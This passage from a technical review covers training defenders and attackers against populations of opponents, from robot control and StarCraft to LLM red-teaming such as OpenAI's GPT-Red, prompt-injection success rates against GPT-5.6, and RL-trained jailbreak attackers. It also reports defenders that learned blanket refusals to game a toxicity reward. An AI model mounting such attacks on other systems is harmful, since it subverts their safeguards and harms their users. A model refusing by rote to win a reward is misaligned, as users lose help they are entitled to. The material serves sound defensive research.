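| Czempin and Gleave | 20 | 25 million | 525 million |
| Czempin and Gleave | 80 | 25 million | 2,025 million |

The decline after three attackers on Hopper could mean that more variety is useless, or that the attackers had become too weak for the robot to learn much from them. Vinitsky and colleagues favour the second explanation but say that they have not proved it. *DiffFP* (2025), a paper on learning competitive behaviour, notes more generally that a finite training budget means stopping each best response early, which fills the population with under-trained policies. The improvement from one attacker to three is more convincing evidence that variety helps, because each attacker had only a third of the training.

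To train each of the 80 opponents fully, the defender's side used about 2 billion extra steps, but this added fewer than 15 million steps to the training a new attacker needed. Czempin and Gleave argue that this can still be acceptable, for instance when a company limits how often outsiders can query its system. They also note that using the compute for more self-play instead usually does little once a policy has converged.

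But self-play defenders varied widely in how hard they were to beat, so training many of them, attacking each one and keeping the toughest might take less compute. Training a self-play defender took 25 million steps and attacking it for the full period took 50 million, so the compute for an 80-opponent run would cover 27 such trials. Czempin and Gleave did not compare this method with training against a population. Their results therefore show that extra compute can make a defender somewhat harder to beat, but not that a population is the best way to use that compute. An equal-compute comparison like the one Pahwa and colleagues make for language models instead tests whether several attackers are worth having when each gets less training.

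### The average can hide the worst case

RAP rewards the robot for its average return across the attackers. Suppose there are three attackers, none of them learning for the moment, and two possible defenders with these returns:

| | Attacker 1 | Attacker 2 | Attacker 3 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender A | 10 | 9 | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| Defender B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Training on the average favours defender A. But a real opponent that discovered attacker 3's method would use it every time, and defender A would get 2, while defender B would get 6.

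If the attackers learned perfectly, the problem would disappear. Attackers 1 and 2 would find attacker 3's method too, or something at least as damaging, and defender A's average would fall to 2 or lower. In general,

$$\min_{\omega_1,\dots,\omega_n}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h(\theta,\omega_i)\;=\;\min_{\omega}\,h(\theta,\omega)$$

because each attacker can minimise its own term separately. The average and the worst case therefore differ only when some attackers have failed to find the best attack, which in practice is most of the time.

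The average returns in Vinitsky and colleagues' experiments obscure large differences between individual tests. With three attackers instead of one, Hopper's return rose from under 1,250 to over 2,000 on five of the eight friction tests, but only from about 500 to about 600 on the other three. Domain randomisation had almost the same average as three attackers, but its return was at least 1,560 on every test. On Ant, the average was slightly higher with three attackers than with one, while the return on the hardest test fell from 420 to 210. Results varied so much between runs that this drop could be due to chance.

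Dong, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding*, replaced the average over all attackers with an average over the k most damaging. With k = 2 in the example above, defender A scores 5.5 and defender B scores 6, so training would favour B. They used ten attackers with k = 3. Each round, their program runs every attacker against the robot, updates only the three most damaging, ranks all ten again and trains the robot against the three that are now most damaging. They average over three attackers rather than using only one so that the robot does not concentrate on a single unlikely disturbance.

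They then trained new attackers against each trained robot. The table gives the robots' normalised returns against the most damaging of these attackers. PPO is the learning algorithm that Vinitsky and colleagues used, and TRPO is an older, related algorithm. Walker2d is a two-legged robot.

| Robot and algorithm | One attacker | Ten attackers, average | Ten attackers, worst three |
|---|---|---|---|
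| Hopper, TRPO | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Half-Cheetah, TRPO | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| Walker2d, TRPO | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Hopper, PPO | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Half-Cheetah, PPO | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| Walker2d, PPO | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.71 |

Averaging over ten attackers was clearly better than using one in only one comparison, Hopper with TRPO, and it was clearly worse for Hopper with PPO. Dong and colleagues let their attackers push on chosen parts of the body, as Pinto and colleagues had, so these results fit the suspicion that a single attacker works better in that set-up. Training against the three attackers that were worst for the defender gave the best result in five of the six comparisons and nearly tied for best in the other. However, many of these figures varied widely between runs, and ranking ten attackers twice a round takes extra simulation.

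Quick, Nilsen and colleagues (2026) found a similar tension between ordinary and worst-case performance in *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control*. They trained a controller to steer two wind turbines while an attacker falsified the turbines' sensor readings. One version trained only against the latest attacker, another against random draws from a pool of all the earlier attackers and ordinary sensor noise, and a third against an attacker that learned at the same time.

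The best controller trained against only the latest attacker produced 8% more power than a standard strategy even in its worst case, while other controllers lost 32% and 39% in theirs. But training against the pool gave the best results in nearly every round when the sensors were accurate or had only ordinary noise. This pattern makes sense, since a growing pool gives the controller less and less practice against the newest attacker. However, Quick and colleagues tested each pairing on only five wind conditions, and the winning controller was the best of a series in which some others had lost the ability to handle ordinary conditions. The experiment also changed which attackers the controller trained against and how old they were, so it does not isolate the effect of their number.

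Worst-case results also depend on how thoroughly testers search for strong attackers. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) describes a test of six defences against 432 attackers, each trained with different settings. Settings that worked against one defence often failed against others, so the full evaluation used 2,328 attackers for each agent. Dong and colleagues trained ten new attackers for each policy, and Czempin and Gleave trained three, so some of their defenders may look strong only because nobody trained an attacker that could beat them.

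### Why several attackers might help

Vinitsky and colleagues say they have no compelling theoretical explanation for RAP's results. The equation above makes them more puzzling, because its right-hand side does not depend on n. If attackers could always find the best attack, one attacker would be as good as ten. Dong and colleagues prove the same thing for a defender that faces the worst of n attackers, and conclude that any benefit from adding attackers must come from the training process.

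Several attackers may help because together they approximate a mixed strategy. The robot and the attackers learn at the same time, so the robot can adapt to the attackers' current behavior. In rock-paper-scissors, it could beat a single attacker that had settled on rock, but no single move beats three attackers that have each settled on a different one. If this is the reason, a single attacker should do just as well if it receives a random number at the start of each episode and can use it to choose the wind's direction. Vinitsky and colleagues suggested this experiment but did not run it.

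Another possibility is that a larger group is more likely to contain one strong attacker. If each attacker has a 30% chance of finding the robot's most serious weakness, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.7ⁿ, or 66% for three attackers and 97% for ten. This would explain why concentrating on the worst three worked well for Dong and colleagues. But the explanation depends on the attackers learning well. If they were untrained random policies, and only 1% of such policies came close to the worst one, a group would need 299 of them to have a 95% chance of including one that did. Dong and colleagues also argue that the number of attackers needed grows only in proportion to the precision wanted, but the theorem they cite gives a minimum number of attackers, so it cannot show that a small number is enough.

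The benefit could also come from training against easier opponents, since some attackers that share a fixed budget may be weak. Dong and colleagues think RAP worked partly because averaging kept the robot from becoming too cautious. If so, weakening a single attacker might work just as well. Vinitsky and colleagues used the same strength limit throughout, so their results cannot rule this out.

Training against different attackers may help even when the attackers do not learn. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) tested this in a simulated company network with two scripted attackers. B-Line goes straight for an important server, while Meander explores each part of the network before moving on. A defender trained against both did slightly better against Meander than one trained against Meander alone, even though it met Meander in only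 half its episodes. The difference was small, but the defender may have learned something from B-Line that also helped against Meander. The benefit cannot have come from attackers moving into openings the defender left, because scripted attackers cannot adapt to the defender.

A defender trained against several attackers can still fail if it handles each one separately. A rival system in the same experiment had one specialist for each attacker and a rule for choosing between them. When the attackers did nothing on about half of their turns, its score worsened by as much as 1,982%, because it chose the B-Line specialist against the slower Meander. A single policy trained against both attackers coped with the change. The two systems also used different network designs, so the specialists may not be the only reason for the difference.

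## Training one attacker against several defenders

An attacker that always faces the same defender can succeed with one trick. If the defender changes between episodes, that trick may fail against the next one. OpenAI's GPT-Red is the largest test of whether varying the defender makes attackers less repetitive. OpenAI had already reported in *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* that automated attackers often repeat known strategies or produce new ones that don't work.

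### How GPT-Red trains

For each training case, the program draws one defender from the group and an ordinary job for it, such as answering a question by searching a company's files. It also draws a goal for the attacker, such as getting the defender to leak private data, and chooses the one place where the attacker may write, usually the output of one tool the defender will use.

The attacker then tries draft attacks on that same defender. After each draft, it can see what the defender did and sometimes also the probabilities the defender assigned to its words. It can write code to test many variants at once. When it chooses to stop or runs out of time, it submits one final attack, and the program discards the practice runs.

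Next, the program checks that the attack follows the rules. A valid attack goes into the defender's job, and the defender continues from there. The program then scores both sides, and reinforcement learning updates them. The defender's reward depends partly on finishing the job, so it gains nothing by refusing to open any files.

Wallace and colleagues describe the defenders as learning alongside the attacker, but this was not true of every experiment.

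| Stage | Defenders | Learning? |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary runs | One | Yes |
| Controlled runs | A small GPT-5 model | Yes |
| Transfer test | Nine | No |
| Final GPT-Red run | Past OpenAI models, up to GPT-5.5 | Yes by the general description, with no breakdown by model |
| Training of GPT-5.6 | GPT-5.6 | Yes, on attacks from the finished GPT-Red |

GPT-5.6 therefore learned from GPT-Red's attacks, but GPT-Red never trained against GPT-5.6.

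### When it pays to probe

In the preliminary runs, attackers trained against a single defender often ended up using only a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues found that training against several defenders, especially ones that resist different kinds of attack, gave the attacker an incentive to find each defender's weakness.

A small example shows when this should work. Suppose there are three defenders, each with its own weak spot. A trick aimed at one defender's weak spot works 90% of the time on that defender and 10% of the time on each of the others. A general trick works 50% of the time on each defender.

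An attacker facing one defender does best by repeating that defender's special trick. Against a defender drawn at random from the three, a special trick has an average success rate of (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1)/3, or about 37%. If the attacker can't tell which defender it has met, its best choice is the general trick, which succeeds 50% of the time, and it becomes just as repetitive as before. Using all three special tricks is better only if the attacker can identify the defender often enough. If it guesses correctly with probability c and otherwise uses a wrong special trick, its success rate is 0.9c + 0.1(1 − c), which beats the general trick when c is above one half.

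More generally, write u(ω, θᵢ) for the success rate of attack strategy ω against defender θᵢ, and pᵢ for how often that defender appears. Then

$$\max_{\omega}\sum_i p_i\,u(\omega,\theta_i)\;\le\;\sum_i p_i\,\max_{\omega}u(\omega,\theta_i)$$

The left side is the attacker's best result with one strategy for all defenders, and the right side is its best result when it fits its strategy to each defender. The difference, 40 percentage points in the example, is the most that probing can add. It is zero when all the defenders share the same worst weakness, so training against a group of near-identical models would not make the attacker more varied.

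### What the GPT-Red experiments show

Wallace and colleagues trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine frozen defenders, then tried the attacks it had found for each defender on the other eight. Many attacks worked on more than one defender, but they did not always transfer. The researchers take the failures to transfer as a sign that the attacker had learned to inspect its opponent and adapt.

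That is plausible, but the search through drafts could produce the same result without any variety of strategy. Suppose an attacker has only one trick, and each wording of it has an independent 10% chance of working on any given defender. If the attacker tests 20 wordings on one defender, it has about an 88% chance of finding one that works, but that wording still has only a 10% chance against the next defender. One could rule this out by giving the same search to an attacker trained against a single defender and comparing the two, but Wallace and colleagues report no such comparison. They also give no figures for the preliminary single-defender runs, and they did not vary the number of defenders while holding everything else fixed.

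They also tested whether the attacker forgets how to beat old opponents, as a player cycling through rock, paper and scissors would. They matched saved copies of the attacker from different points in training against saved copies of the defender. Later attackers were almost always better than earlier ones against every copy of the defender. This is encouraging for self-play, but it is weak evidence about the effect of having several defenders, because the controlled runs seem to have used only one. In other experiments, attackers trained against a frozen defender did well mainly against that defender and were more likely to repeat themselves. So some of GPT-Red's breadth may come from training against defenders that learn, regardless of how many there are.

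GPT-Red had other advantages. It started from GPT-5.5, which, without extra training, was about as good as human red-teamers when it wrote a single attack and much better when it could test drafts. GPT-Red then trained on tasks involving web browsing, email, coding and images, with about as much compute as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement learning of its main models. In a recreation of a public prompt-injection contest, it found working attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the human contestants, according to OpenAI's announcement, *Unlocking Self-Improvement for Robustness* (2026). It is unknown how much of this success is due to the group of defenders.

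### How robust GPT-5.6 became

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. On the held-out attacks and task types, the model's resistance rate rose above 50% in every test and reached 89% in the best one. For a family of attacks that imitate the defender's own reasoning, the resistance rate rose from 5.2% with GPT-5.1 to 95.9% with GPT-5.6. According to OpenAI's announcement, the model kept its ordinary abilities, and the safety gains did not come from refusing legitimate requests.

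OpenAI also ran GPT-Red directly against the three versions of GPT-5.6: Sol (the largest), Terra and Luna. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that about 0.05% of attempts succeeded against Sol when the attacker wrote to the model as a user. When the attacker hid instructions in material the model was reading, 3.77% succeeded against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna.

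These figures measure resistance to the attacker that supplied the training data. Evidence from other attacks is mixed. GPT-5.6 resisted every human-written attack from the contest, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that Sol resisted jailbreaks about as well as GPT-5.5 did. Jailbreaks try to get harmful help out of a model, and GPT-Red had trained less on them, so the improvement may be limited to the kinds of attack it trained on.

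An attacker trained directly against GPT-5.6 did far better than GPT-Red. *Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trained a small open model to attack Luna and then Terra on simulated agent tasks. Single attempts succeeded 69.6% of the time against Luna and 18.3% against Terra. The tasks and settings differed from OpenAI's, so the numbers are not directly comparable. Still, the result resembles the simulated runner's loss to a newly trained blocker. Adding defenders to GPT-Red's training could not have fully prevented such losses, because GPT-5.6 would still have learned from an attacker that had stopped learning.

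### Weaker defenders keep the attacker learning

Training against several defenders can also help an attacker that would otherwise never succeed and so have nothing to learn from. Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, found that reward stayed near zero when they trained an attacker directly against a well-defended model. An attacker trained only against Llama 3.1 8B, an easy target, succeeded 0% of the time against GPT-4o, while one trained against both models at once succeeded 98% of the time.

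Wen and colleagues sent every attack to both defenders and gave partial credit for beating one. Suppose beating either defender alone earns 0.5 and beating both earns 1. If one attack in a group of eight beats both defenders, three beat only the weaker one and four fail, the group's average is about 0.31 and the advantages are roughly +2.0, +0.5 and −0.9. The update most strongly favours the attack that beat both. If none had beaten the stronger defender, the attacker could still have learned from its successes against the weaker one. When Wen and colleagues withheld the partial credit, training was much slower and produced weaker attacks.

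This works only if some attacks that beat the easy defender can also beat the strong one. When Yin and colleagues used the same method with Llama 3.1 8B and the GPT-5.6 models, the attacker never succeeded against either Luna or Terra. Training it against one defender after another worked better. The table shows how often at least one of ten attempts succeeded against the final defender.

| Defenders, in order of training | Success within ten attempts |
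|---|---|
| Luna only | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, then Luna | 1.4% |
| GPT-5-nano, then Luna | 87.5% |
| Terra only | 0% |
| GPT-5-nano, then Terra | 1.6% |
| GPT-5-nano, then Luna, then Terra | 45.0% |

A group of defenders with closely spaced strengths might provide these steps without anyone planning the order. GPT-Red's defenders may have done so, since they included successive generations of OpenAI's models. When Wallace and colleagues took attacks from GPT-Red's training and replayed them on other GPT versions, the attacks worked up to almost twice as often on the earlier GPT-5 models. They did not test training without the weaker defenders.

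An attacker that already succeeds sometimes may learn better by training against a strong defender. *Learning to Attack and Defend* reports that training against a single, relatively strong model produced attacks that were more effective and transferred better to new models. Without further training, Yin and colleagues' final attacker succeeded within ten attempts in 22% to 95% of cases against six models it had not seen in training. So an attacker can learn to beat unfamiliar defenders without training against many at once.

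### One attack sent to every defender

GPT-Red attacks one defender at a time and can probe it first, whereas Wen and colleagues' attacker must write a single attack that goes to all the defenders, without probing any of them. This is the left side of the inequality above, where the best choice is one trick that works on every defender. Each of their attackers did settle on one pattern, so uniform that Wen and colleagues say one could discard the attacker and reuse its template. Runs with different random seeds found different patterns, which is an argument for training several attackers.

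Rewarding variety directly is difficult. Wen and colleagues tried four such rewards, and the attackers earned them with superficial changes while keeping the same underlying trick. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) found that a diversity reward improved both variety and success on new goals in some runs but made others collapse.

Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TriPlay-RL*, combined a diversity penalty with several defenders. They trained an attacker, a defender and an evaluator in turn, with the evaluator learning to judge the defender's replies. Each attack went to the learning defender and to two other models, Llama 3.1 8B and GLM-4.6. The attacker's reward was

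$$R=\sum_i w_i R_i+R_{\text{sem}}-P_{\text{div}}$$

where Rᵢ is the score for the result against defender i and wᵢ is that defender's weight. The attacker also earned R_sem for keeping the meaning of the original request and paid P_div for resembling its earlier successful attacks.

When Tan and colleagues removed the two extra defenders, the attacker became less successful against all three models they tested. This suggests that the extra defenders helped the attacks generalise, although each attack also got feedback from three models rather than one. Tan and colleagues did not measure how the extra defenders affected the variety of attacks.

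Tan and colleagues measured variety in a separate experiment, but it changed other parts of the system. They removed the diversity penalty, the training of the defender and evaluator, or both. The diversity score is one minus the average similarity between attacks, so a score near zero means the attacks are almost identical.

| Defender and evaluator learn | Diversity penalty | Diversity score | Success against Nemotron Nano 8B | Success against Llama 3.1 8B |
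|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.588 | 85.4% | 6.6% |
| Yes | No | 0.514 | 90.9% | 6.0% |
| No | Yes | 0.156 | 95.1% | 2.8% |
| No | No | 0.004 | 98.2% | 0.2% |

Tan and colleagues say they kept the rest of the set-up identical, so the attacker in the last row presumably still trained against three defenders. If so, training against three frozen defenders did not stop it from producing nearly identical attacks. It also had almost no success against Llama 3.1 8B, one of the three. A weighted sum allows this because an attacker can get most of the reward from the easier defenders. Letting the defender and evaluator learn made far more difference than the penalty did. The penalty's effect is also hard to interpret because the penalty uses the same kinds of similarity as the score.

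### One versatile attacker or many specialists

Wallace and colleagues want a single attacker varied enough for a defender to train against at length, without many specialised attackers. This could work because, by the inequality, an attacker that always identifies its opponent can match a set of specialists, one for each defender. What it learns from one defender may also help against another.

Attacking a model is harder when the attacker cannot probe it. The table shows some of the success rates Wen and colleagues measured when they tested attackers on models other than the attackers' own targets. Every attacker also trained against Llama 3.1 8B.

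| Trained against | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 7% | 1% | 56% | 38% |
| GPT-5-mini | 5% | 92% | 0% | 4% | 2% |
| GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 | 63% | 29% | 72% | 18% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63% | 5% | 0% | 92% | 10% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 26% | 2% | 0% | 24% | 77% |

Using the best attacker for each model would give an average success rate of 86%, while no single attacker averages more than 40%. The attacker trained on both GPT-5 models comes closest to being versatile. It was the only attacker to do well against GPT-5, but it succeeded only 29% of the time against GPT-5-mini, compared with 92% for the specialist. But Wen and colleagues did not train an attacker against all five models, and a versatile attacker that could probe its target might do much better.

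Training against a second defender does not always weaken an attacker against the first. When Yin and colleagues continued training their Luna attacker against Terra, its success rate against Luna within ten attempts rose from 87.5% to 93.8%. Some of that gain may have come from the longer training rather than from the second defender.

Wallace and colleagues read GPT-Red's attacks to judge their variety and found them diverse even within the same task. They did not compare GPT-Red with a set of specialist attackers. Their tests of GPT-5.6 used separate attackers specialised in three kinds of attack, as well as one trained against ten defenders. Specialists were still useful for testing, even if GPT-Red could have replaced them.

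An attacker that uses many tricks across defenders may still use only one against each. In the example with three defenders, an attacker that recognises the first defender uses the same trick on it every time. A new model trained against this attacker would mostly see one trick until it learned to block it, and a frozen attacker might not have a good second one. Several separately trained attackers could expose different weaknesses from the start, unless they had all found the same trick. GPT-Red might manage this alone, since Wallace and colleagues say that examples or general guidance can steer it towards particular strategies. A useful comparison would train two copies of a defender with equal compute, one against a steered GPT-Red and the other against several specialists, and then test both against new attacks.

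## Choosing which opponents to train against

A defender that trains against ten specialist attackers also needs a rule for how often to meet each one, because the rule can determine whether any of them can still beat it after training. Suppose that in rock-paper-scissors nine attackers always play rock and the tenth always plays scissors. If the program draws attackers with equal probability, as RAP does, the defender's best reply is paper, which scores 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on average but loses to the scissors attacker every time. If the program draws the scissors attacker in more than a third of episodes, the best reply is rock, which neither kind of attacker can beat.

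### Fictitious play

In fictitious play, each new policy is a best response to all the opponent's earlier policies, weighted equally. *Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers* (2021) traces the method to a 1951 paper by Brown. In two-player zero-sum games, the mixture of all the policies so far approaches a Nash equilibrium, but it can take many policies to get close.

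If both players in rock-paper-scissors start with rock, the best response is paper. Paper is also the best response to one rock and one paper, but against one rock and two papers, paper and scissors tie. If ties go to the move that was not just added, the first twelve policies are, in order, one rock, two papers, three scissors, three rocks and three papers. The mixture is then 4/12 rock, 5/12 paper and 3/12 scissors, and an opponent can still gain an average of 1/12 per game against it.

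Nine of those twelve policies are duplicates, which only change how much weight each distinct policy gets. If each policy were a neural network, nine of the twelve training runs would have produced a policy the population already had. Lanctot and colleagues criticize fictitious play for this, and their method calculates the weights instead of adding duplicates.

### Solving for the mixture

The method is policy-space response oracles (PSRO). Each side starts with one or more policies, and the program repeats four steps:

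1. Play every attacker against every defender and record the average results in a payoff table.
2. Solve the table as a small game to get a mixture for each side.
3. Use reinforcement learning to train a new policy for each side against the other side's mixture, whose policies stay frozen.
4. Add the new policies to the populations.

Suppose both sides already have rock and paper. The table shows the defender's return.

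| Defender plays | Attacker plays rock | Attacker plays paper |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 |

Paper does better than rock whether the opponent plays rock or paper, so the solution puts all the weight on paper. Against paper, rock scores −1, paper 0 and scissors +1, so each side learns scissors. Adding scissors creates five new pairings to play. The solution to the full table gives each move a weight of one third. No new policy can gain anything against it, so the process stops.

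With equal weights, each side would instead have learned paper a second time, because against half rock and half paper, rock scores −0.5, scissors scores 0 and paper scores +0.5.

Several older methods use the same loop but weight the opponent's policies differently. Training only against the latest policy leads to the endless cycle described earlier. Taking the weights from the table's equilibrium gives the double oracle algorithm of 2003, which adds single moves where PSRO adds trained policies. In the worst case, such as rock-paper-scissors, the loop has to find every policy in the game, but Lanctot and colleagues cite evidence that many longer games need far fewer.

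*Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) explains that PSRO converges to an equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game as long as each side keeps adding new policies. This is harder with neural networks because, as *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles* (2022) points out, reinforcement learning is not guaranteed to find a good best response. If a new attacker gains nothing, the defenders may be at equilibrium, or the attacker may have received no training signal, and the payoff table looks the same in both cases. *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (2019) adds that the guarantees do not extend beyond two-player zero-sum games, which excludes most chatbot training.

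An equilibrium mixture may give an old opponent zero probability, so a new policy gets no practice against it. Lanctot and colleagues therefore spread part of the probability equally across all opponents. In a small poker game, spreading 40% this way lowered exploitability the most. With ten opponents, each would then appear in at least 4% of episodes.

"A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning" tests whether training against a mixture of policies helps agents cope with unfamiliar opponents. In Laser Tag, pairs of agents trained together and were then matched with agents from other training runs. The players' combined score fell by 34% on the smallest map and 72% on the largest. A parallel version of PSRO, which trains a fixed number of levels of policies at once, cut those losses to 5.5% and 15%. On the largest map, five levels did almost as well as ten, but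 with three levels the loss was 25%.

In the poker game, a version of fictitious play built on neural networks ended up less exploitable than PSRO, though PSRO improved faster at first and won more from weak fixed opponents. Lanctot and colleagues suspect that fictitious play ended up less exploitable because it learns how to randomise at each decision, while PSRO picks one whole policy at the start of each game.

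### AlphaStar's league

DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) was the first AI to reach the top league of StarCraft II, a video game in which players build armies and fight in real time. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe training it with twelve learning agents: three main agents (one for each of the game's races), three main exploiters and six league exploiters.

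| Role | Trains against |
|---|---|
| Main agent | Current main agents and all past players, with more games against those that beat it |
| Main exploiter | Current main agents only |
| League exploiter | All past players, with more games against those that beat it |

All twelve agents started from networks that imitated human players. Each periodically added a frozen copy of itself to the league, which grew to almost 900 players over 44 days. The final main agents ranked above 99.8% of human players on the game's official server.

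An exploiter does not need to be a good player overall. A main exploiter is useful if it finds one trick that beats a main agent, even if all other agents could easily beat that trick. The blocker that won by lying on the ground would have been useful in this role. The program periodically reset the exploiters to the imitation network so that they would look for new tricks. Over time, the main exploiters won less often, which Vinyals and colleagues take as a sign that the main agents had become more robust.

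To measure what each role contributed, they ran smaller leagues on one map with one race. On the Elo rating scale, a 284-point lead corresponds to winning about 84% of games. The last column shows how well the whole league does against an opposing population when each side uses its best mix of players.

| League | Elo of main agents | Whole-league score |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
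| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With league exploiters as well | 1,824 | 62% |

The exploiters improved the main agents and helped the league as a whole even more. These runs were limited to 10 billion steps. If that limit applied to each agent separately, the larger leagues also trained for more steps in total, which could explain part of the gain.

A second comparison used only main agents and varied how their opponents were chosen. Drawing equally from all past players, as in fictitious play, gave an Elo of 1,143. Favouring opponents that beat the agent raised it to 1,273. Pure self-play reached 1,519, and an even mix of self-play and the second rule reached 1,540. But the agent trained by pure self-play forgot more, and its lowest win rate against its own past versions averaged 46%, compared with about 70% under the other three rules. The best and worst rules differed by 397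 points, more than the exploiters added.

Few groups had the resources to copy the full system. *TStarBot-X* (2020) rebuilt the league with one main agent and four exploiters, and generated training games at 1/73 of AlphaStar's speed. A league may need fewer exploiters if they are better at their task. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* reports that exploiters trained towards specific goals were much better at finding weaknesses than AlphaStar's.

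### How many opponents a learner needs

In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) propose that the choice of opponents should depend on how good the learner already is. They picture a game's strategies as a spinning top, where height is a strategy's overall strength and the width at each height is the number of strategies of similar strength that beat one another in cycles. The top is widest in the middle because there are many ways to be mediocre, each with its own strengths and weaknesses, but few ways to play perfectly or to lose to everyone.

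A simplified version shows why this affects how large the population needs to be. Suppose strategies fall into layers, every strategy beats everything in the layers below, and the middle layer has five strategies. If a population contains all five, a new policy that beats every member must come from a higher layer, because no strategy can beat itself. If the population contains only three, the new policy could be one of the other two, and training could keep moving around the middle layer without improving.

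The middle layers can be enormous. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. Their proof uses players that signal their identity with their early moves, then win or lose on purpose depending on the opponent. Nobody would deliberately play this way, but the proof shows that no population could cover every possible weak strategy.

They also tested population size in nine real games, using about 1,000 sampled agents per game. At each step, the program replaced the oldest member of the population with the weakest available agent that beat the population on average. Small populations kept cycling through the same agents. Above a certain size, which varied between games, almost all runs reached the strongest agent. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) did a similar analysis with records of human games and found that a population of 50 was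 enough.

A learner that starts with more skill should need fewer opponents. This may be why imitating human play mattered so much to AlphaStar. In the smaller experiments, an agent trained without human data had an Elo of 149, compared with 1,540 for the full method. Language models also start with a great deal of skill, so a small population might be enough for them.

Applying this theory to attackers and defenders requires care, because it assumes a zero-sum game with a finite number of strategies and no element of chance, in which both players have the same options. Czarnecki and colleagues make unequal games fit by having each player take both roles in turn. They also have no easy way to calculate the width of the middle layer in advance.

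Some games don't have this shape. In Colonel Blotto, where two players divide their soldiers among several battlefields, the number of strategies a player has to mix grows with skill. A defender that has to spread limited attention over many weak points may be in a similar position. If so, it would need more opponents as it improved.

### Populations of language models

*Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2023) applied PSRO to chatbots in a contest called the Red Team Game. Each conversation has three rounds. The first uses an attack from an existing dataset, and the attacker writes the other two. A separate model scores the toxicity of each reply, and scores above zero count as harmful. All the models had 3 billion parameters.

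In every iteration, Ma and colleagues trained a new attacker against the current mixture of defenders and a new defender against the current mixture of attackers. Each needed about 20,000 conversations. The attacker also earned a bonus for making the population more varied. Write Ω for the existing attackers, σ for the mixture of defenders and U for the attacker's expected toxicity score. The new attacker ω solves

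$$\max_{\omega}\; U(\omega,\sigma)+\tau f(\Omega\cup\{\omega\}),\qquad f(\Omega)=\sum_{i,j} D(\zeta_i,\zeta_j)$$

where ζᵢ is a numerical summary of what attacker i writes, D measures the distance between two summaries, and τ sets the size of the bonus. The convergence proof requires τ to shrink towards zero. Otherwise, the new attacker would keep giving up some success for the sake of being different, and would not be a true best response.

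Over 15 iterations, exploitability fell from 6.2 to about 0.8 on the toxicity scale. The attack success rate fell from 52% to 1% in the first round, where the attacks came from the dataset, and ended at about 10% in the later rounds, where attackers and defenders had improved together.

Ma and colleagues also trained an attacker and a defender against fixed opponents, then tested them against policies from the populations.

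| Attacker | Defender | Average toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Trained against the starting attacker | −9.65 |
| From the population | Trained against the starting attacker | +7.43 |
| Trained against the starting defender | Starting model | +10.02 |
| Trained against the starting defender | From the population | −6.90 |

The policies trained against one fixed opponent beat that opponent easily but lost to the populations. However, each population run trained up to 15 policies on each side, and the opponents changed during training. The comparison did not include a single pair in which both sides learned, or a single pair given as much total training as a population. It therefore cannot separate the effect of having a population from the effects of changing opponents and extra compute.

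The benefit also took several iterations to appear. Ma and colleagues tested the attackers from iterations 5 and 12 on larger open models and measured success in the third round. The iteration 12 attacker succeeded 28% of the time against Mistral 7B and 13% against the largest Llama 2 model. The iteration 5 attacker succeeded 9% and 3% of the time, about the same as the attacker trained against a fixed defender (10% and 3%).

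The effect of the diversity bonus is unclear because Ma and colleagues report no run without it. The population's attackers kept more variety in their wording than the attacker trained against a fixed defender, and five of them concentrated on different topics. For example, violence accounted for 26% of one attacker's prompts and about 1% of another's. But the changing defenders could have produced this variety without the bonus.

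The spread of scores between attackers and defenders rose during training and then fell, which they also interpret as evidence for the spinning top. The theory predicts this pattern, but differences in overall strength could produce it without any cycles. Finding cycles would require checking the table for groups of policies that beat one another in turn.

Using populations did not keep the defenders from becoming passive either. They learned to begin with "As an AI Language Model" and then refuse, because the toxicity model rewarded it. Ma and colleagues tried to filter out refusals with a list of phrases, but the defenders found other ways to refuse. This fits the earlier proof that changing the attackers cannot make refusing a bad choice if it carries no penalty.

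### The cost of the payoff table

With n attackers and m defenders, the payoff table has n × m entries, and the program may have to play many games to estimate each one. When both sides go from k policies to k + 1, the table gains 2k + 1 entries. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) identifies these games as the part of PSRO that takes the most computation.

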